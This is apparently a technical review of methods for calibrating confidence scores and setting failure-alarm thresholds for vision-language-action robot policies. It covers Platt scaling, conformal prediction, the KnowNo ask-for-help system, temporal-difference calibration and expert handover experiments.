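Platt scaling, which Huang and colleagues applied to the prompt ensemble, converts a score into a probability using two numbers, α and β, fitted to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on earlier attempts. If α = 10 and β = −8, scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 become probabilities of 0.82, 0.62 and 0.38. Platt scaling doesn't change the robot's actions, and it preserves the ranking of attempts as long as α is positive.

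Fitting two numbers doesn't take many attempts, but some of them have to be failures. When Huang and colleagues tested π₀.₅, they used 50 labelled attempts per task set to fit them. The policy succeeded about 91% of the time, so each fit included only four or five failures.

A single conversion may not suit every part of an action. OpenVLA's confidence is an average over seven tokens, and the training data may cover some kinds of movement much better than others. Nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, for example, but few may turn the wrist by 90 degrees. Zollo and Zemel found that expected calibration error (ECE) differed by up to a factor of two between these action dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst. They therefore fit a separate pair of numbers for each dimension d and average the results:

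Confidence = (1 / D) Σ_d 1 / (1 + e^(−(α_d p_d + β_d)))

Here p_d is the probability of the chosen token. With seven dimensions, the software fits 14 numbers instead of two. In tests on OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the researchers fitted these numbers on a random fifth of the attempts, measured ECE on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The separate fits consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases. A 20% reduction would lower an ECE of 0.05 to about 0.04. A lower ECE doesn't show that the score separates successes from failures any better. The method needs at least one separate token for each dimension, so it doesn't work with NORA, whose tokens mix the dimensions, or with flow-matching policies.

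### Weighing the cost of a failure

If the probabilities are reliable, the threshold can come from costs. Assuming that a person's help would prevent the failure, the robot should ask when

(1 − probability of success) × cost of failure > cost of asking

If breaking the glass is 20 times as bad as interrupting someone, the robot should ask whenever the probability of failure exceeds 5%.

Help doesn't always prevent the failure, however. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how much better the outcome would be if the robot intervened now instead of continuing. After a glass has shattered on the floor, failure is certain, but asking for help can't save it. The best response also depends on what the robot is unsure about:

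| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The glass is in a familiar position and in full view | Continue |
| The robot's arm hides the stem | Look again |
| Two glasses on the table match the instruction | Ask which one |
| The glass has broken | Stop |

A confidence score alone can't distinguish the second situation from the third.

### Setting a false-alarm limit

A developer may not know the costs or have any recorded failures. Split conformal prediction instead sets a threshold that limits false alarms, using only successful attempts. It works for any uncertainty score:

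1. The robot completes n successful attempts that nobody used to train the policy or the score.
2. The software records the highest uncertainty score in each attempt.
3. It sorts these n scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold.
4. During later attempts, it raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

For a false-alarm limit α, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives

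k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 20 successful attempts and a limit of 10%, this is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest score. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks 20th or 21st, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%.

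The highest usable threshold is the largest of the 20 scores, which a new success has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of exceeding. If the limit on the false alarm rate is lower than that, the threshold would have to be the 21st of 20 scores. Since there is no such score, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

| Successful attempts | Lowest limit that the method can guarantee | Threshold for a 10% limit |
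|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10th smallest score |
| 20 | 4.8% | 19th smallest score |
| 100 | 1.0% | 91st smallest score |

On the real robot, Römer and colleagues had only ten successful attempts per task. A threshold equal to the largest recorded score is fragile because one unusual attempt can determine it. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that, with 20 attempts and a 5% limit, a single outlier could raise the threshold so much that some methods missed many failures.

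Recording the highest score in each attempt makes the limit apply to the whole attempt. If the software instead allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent moments, 39% of successful attempts would trigger at least one.

The 10% limit is also an average over all the sets of 20 attempts that the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate has a 39% chance of exceeding 10% and a 7% chance of exceeding 20%. Leaving out the "+ 1" in the formula makes the limit only approximate, as *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) acknowledges about its own thresholds. With 20 attempts, the software would then use the 18th smallest score, and the average false-alarm rate would be 14%.

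A threshold can also change during the task, which is useful if uncertainty normally rises when the gripper touches something. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages the scores of successful attempts at each moment, then uses other successful attempts to determine how far a score may rise above that average. This method requires attempts to progress at similar speeds. Lee and Har use a constant threshold because a robot may work faster or slower in new conditions.

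### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded attempts and the new one is equally likely. If someone moves the camera after the first 20 attempts, the new attempt differs systematically from the others, and its score may be more likely to land in some places in the ranking than in others. *Robust Validation* (2020) notes that the guarantee fails even if only the inputs change.

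Smaller changes can also make a threshold unreliable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot. A threshold may still work well after such a change, but this has to be tested. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, successful attempts had similar scores on familiar and new tasks. Römer and colleagues tested two novelty detectors in three environments, two of which had altered scenes. On average, logpZO flagged 42% of successes and RND-OE flagged 46%, even though their thresholds had been set using successful attempts.

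Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. Suppose the uncertainty score is a random number unrelated to the task. With 20 successful attempts and a 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm meets the limit with a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, but it detects only 9.5% of failures.

Choosing a threshold that limits missed failures requires labelled examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which limits both the share of successes that trigger a false alarm and the share of failures that occur before any alarm. It accepts a candidate threshold only if binomial tests support both limits, and it sets no threshold if none passes. To show with 95% confidence that a single candidate misses at most 10% of failures, a developer needs at least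 29 recorded failures, all detected in time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

### KnowNo

The best-known early robot system to use conformal prediction in this way is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built around a text-only language model. The model received a written description of the scene and chose the robot's next step:

1. The model wrote four possible steps, and the software added "an option not listed here".
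2. The model gave each of the five options a probability.
3. The software kept every option whose probability reached a threshold.
4. If one option remained, the robot carried it out. Otherwise, it asked a person to choose.

If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the model might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, both bowls remain candidates, so the robot asks which one the person means.

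The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction on 400 examples with known right answers, which limits how often the software discards the right option. To keep the right option 85% of the time, the basic formula sets the threshold at the 60th lowest probability the model gave to a right answer. The researchers made it slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible sets of examples rather than only on average.

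For tasks with several steps, they recorded the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct answer at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, for the same reason that recording the highest uncertainty score covers a whole attempt.

In 50 trials, a real robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked in 92% of the trials and 58% of the steps. KnowNo still met its planning target in a kitchen task after a switch to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Conformal prediction can thus reach a target with a poor confidence score by asking more questions.

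KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than methods without a guarantee. One alternative ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often the model chose each option. This worked well at some settings but took 20 times as long, and in some scenes none of the 20 runs chose the right option.

The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is correct, that the person answers faithfully and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen. The plan was right in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

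### From one step to the whole attempt

KnowNo's model estimates which step is right, but a robot deciding whether to stop needs the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Multiplying the step probabilities can give too low or too high an estimate of this. In an example adapted from Lin and colleagues, two steps depend on curtains that are open on half of all days. Each step has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But the attempt succeeds half the time if both steps need the curtains open, and never if one needs them open and the other needs them closed.

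A failed step doesn't always cause the attempt to fail, because a robot that misses a cup can try again. The software should therefore compare its confidence at each moment with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues recommend doing this separately for early and late moments. In their tests on software agents, combining all moments hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

### Calibration over the course of a task

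Zollo and Zemel measured calibration at 100 points during each attempt for OpenVLA and a compressed version of it on three task sets. In all six combinations of model and task set, ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through the attempt, then levelled off or returned towards their starting values. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

The early improvement probably occurs because the robot has more evidence by then. It may have seen the glass from close up, for example, or started to drift away from it. The later decline occurs because the score measures the VLA's confidence in its next action, which can stay high after a mistake that the robot can't undo.

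Averaging all the confidence estimates made so far improved the Brier score throughout the task, because failed attempts received relatively low averages. But it generally worsened ECE, because those averages were still far too high. Near the end, attempts in the lowest-confidence group almost never succeeded, although their average confidence remained high. Recalibration might correct this overconfidence, since the averages already rank attempts usefully.

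Zollo and Zemel illustrate how a robot could use these results when putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the robot only if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that point in the task and its gripper is touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one attempt, confidence started low but recovered, and the robot succeeded. In another, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle over, though the rule could have stopped it before contact.

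These examples are hand-picked. In another attempt, which succeeded, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp. The rule also depends on how much of the attempt has passed, which the researchers calculated after it ended. A working robot would have to estimate this from the images or the usual duration of the task.

### Temporal-difference calibration

A developer can train a small network to predict success from everything that has happened so far, instead of rescaling a score at each moment. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that the prediction with the lowest expected Brier score at any moment is the true probability of eventual success given the history so far. This probability is the policy's value function, which reinforcement learning researchers often estimate with temporal-difference learning.

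Their method, TDQC, trains the network f in five steps:

1. The robot makes many attempts, and someone labels each as a success (y = 1) or a failure (y = 0).
2. The network reads the action probabilities or the VLA's internal features up to time t and predicts the probability of success.
3. At every moment except the last, training moves this prediction closer to the prediction for the next moment.
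4. At the last moment, T, training moves the prediction closer to the actual outcome.
5. The "next" predictions come from an older copy of the network, f⁻, which the software updates from time to time to keep training stable.

If hₜ is the history up to time t, the loss for one attempt is

Loss = Σₜ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where the sum runs over all moments before the last. The outcome first affects the final prediction, and repeated training carries that information back to earlier moments. The usual method compares every prediction directly with the outcome.

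Suppose a robot reaches the same position above a mug in 100 attempts, ten of which began on the left and 90 on the right. From that position, 70% succeed. The usual method estimates the chance of success from the left using only the ten attempts that began there, which gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Temporal-difference training can use the estimate for the shared position, which draws on all 100 attempts and has a standard error of about 5 points. This is valid only if the starting side no longer affects the chance of success once the robot is above the mug.

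The next table compares the two kinds of training for networks whose only input is action probabilities. The results are for tasks that weren't in the training data, averaged over 21 random splits of the tasks. The UniVLA here is a different model from the one Zollo and Zemel tested.

| VLA and setting | Brier, usual training | Brier, TDQC | AUROC, usual training | AUROC, TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
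| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

TDQC had a lower Brier score in all five settings. Training on outcomes also mattered in itself. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, averaging the action probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.364 and an AUROC of 0.48, which is about chance.

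Some of the LIBERO Brier scores may look too good because the number of steps taken can help reveal the outcome, as with VLAConf's halfway results. This can't explain the gains on the real arms, where all attempts at a task had the same length. The AUROCs avoid the problem by cutting every attempt to the length of the shortest attempt at the same task. On the Franka arm, half the attempts succeeded, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25, and TDQC's 0.228 is only slightly better.

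With the same type of network taking internal features as input, TDQC improved the Brier score in five of six settings but the AUROC in only three. The largest gain was for π₀ on LIBERO, where the Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.097 and the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.83.

A network trained on one robot may be useless on another. The OpenVLA network trained on LIBERO had an AUROC of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.413 when applied directly to the WidowX arm. A developer would need new labelled attempts for each type of robot.

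### Handing control to an expert

To test whether a confidence score can improve a robot's success rate, Huang and colleagues used VLAConf to decide when π₀.₅ should get help. They ran 300 attempts at ten simulated LIBERO tasks. When confidence was low, a stronger policy took over once, for up to four action chunks, and then returned control to π₀.₅.

| Help | Share of attempts with help | Success rate |
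|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.7% |
| At random | 9.0% | 89.7% |
| VLAConf | 10.0% | 94.7% |
| VLAConf | 20.0% | 94.3% |
| VLAConf | 30.0% | 92.0% |
| At a fixed time | 27.3% | 94.0% |
| In every attempt | 100% | 92.3% |
| Expert throughout | – | 97.7% |

The robot succeeded 18 more times with help in 30 attempts than with no help. The 95% confidence intervals for its success rate don't overlap (92.3 to 97.0% with help, 85.3 to 91.7% without). Help given at random made little difference, so VLAConf was evidently good at identifying the attempts that needed it.

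Helping in more attempts didn't raise success further, and helping in every attempt led to lower success than helping in 10% of them. A brief takeover may disrupt an attempt that was going well, for instance if the expert leaves the arm in a position unlike those in π₀.₅'s training data. When the expert helped in around 30% of attempts, handing over at a fixed time worked at least as well as using VLAConf.

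The researchers first ran all 300 attempts without help, recorded the highest risk score in each, and then selected the 30 attempts with the highest scores. This selection can't be made during a task, because it depends on how high the risk score will rise later and on the scores of attempts that haven't happened yet. Failed attempts also run until the time limit, which gives their scores more time to reach a high value. Huang and colleagues therefore call the result a retrospective analysis. In a live test, they would instead set a threshold using separate attempts, apply it to new ones as they happen, and report both the success rate and how often the robot asked for help.

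VLAConf's results on a real robot are another reason for caution. Its Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's success rate would have scored better, at about 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. On these tasks, a threshold on VLAConf's probabilities might not have identified the attempts that needed help.

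### How many samples fit into the time available

A robot that samples answers or actions also has to finish before it needs to act. If it runs the model K times in sequence,

K ≤ time available / time per run

At 65 milliseconds per run, a robot can draw three samples in 200 milliseconds or 15 in a second, and more with parallel hardware. The delay matters most when the robot is about to touch something. A gripper moving at 10 cm per second travels about 7 cm during the 713 milliseconds that the prompt ensemble took, but less than 1 cm during a 65-millisecond query. Running a second fine-tuned copy of a policy adds 32 to 89 milliseconds.

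Too few samples can make a threshold useless. Suppose a robot asks a VLM "Is the gripper holding the glass?" five times at each check and uses the share of minority answers as its uncertainty score. With two possible answers, the score can't exceed 0.4. Suppose also that the threshold is the 19th smallest of the highest scores from 20 successful attempts. If two of those attempts reached 0.4, the threshold is 0.4 and no score can exceed it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the robot misses every failure because the alarm never sounds.

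A robot can save time by sampling only when a score that is faster to compute is low. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA in simulation. At each moment, their software sampled ten actions, simulated one step of each and chose the action with the highest predicted probability of success. This raised the success rate on three new tasks to 55%, compared with 50% for the same search with a network trained in the usual way. Skipping the search when the network already predicted success saved almost half the extra computation and lowered the success rate only slightly. A real robot would need a model that predicts the results of its actions.

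A robot can pause before a risky movement. For example, it could hover above a wine glass while it draws more samples or looks from another angle, then lower the gripper only if the new confidence score is above a threshold. The developer would have to set that threshold using attempts that include the same pauses and extra samples, because both can change the scores.
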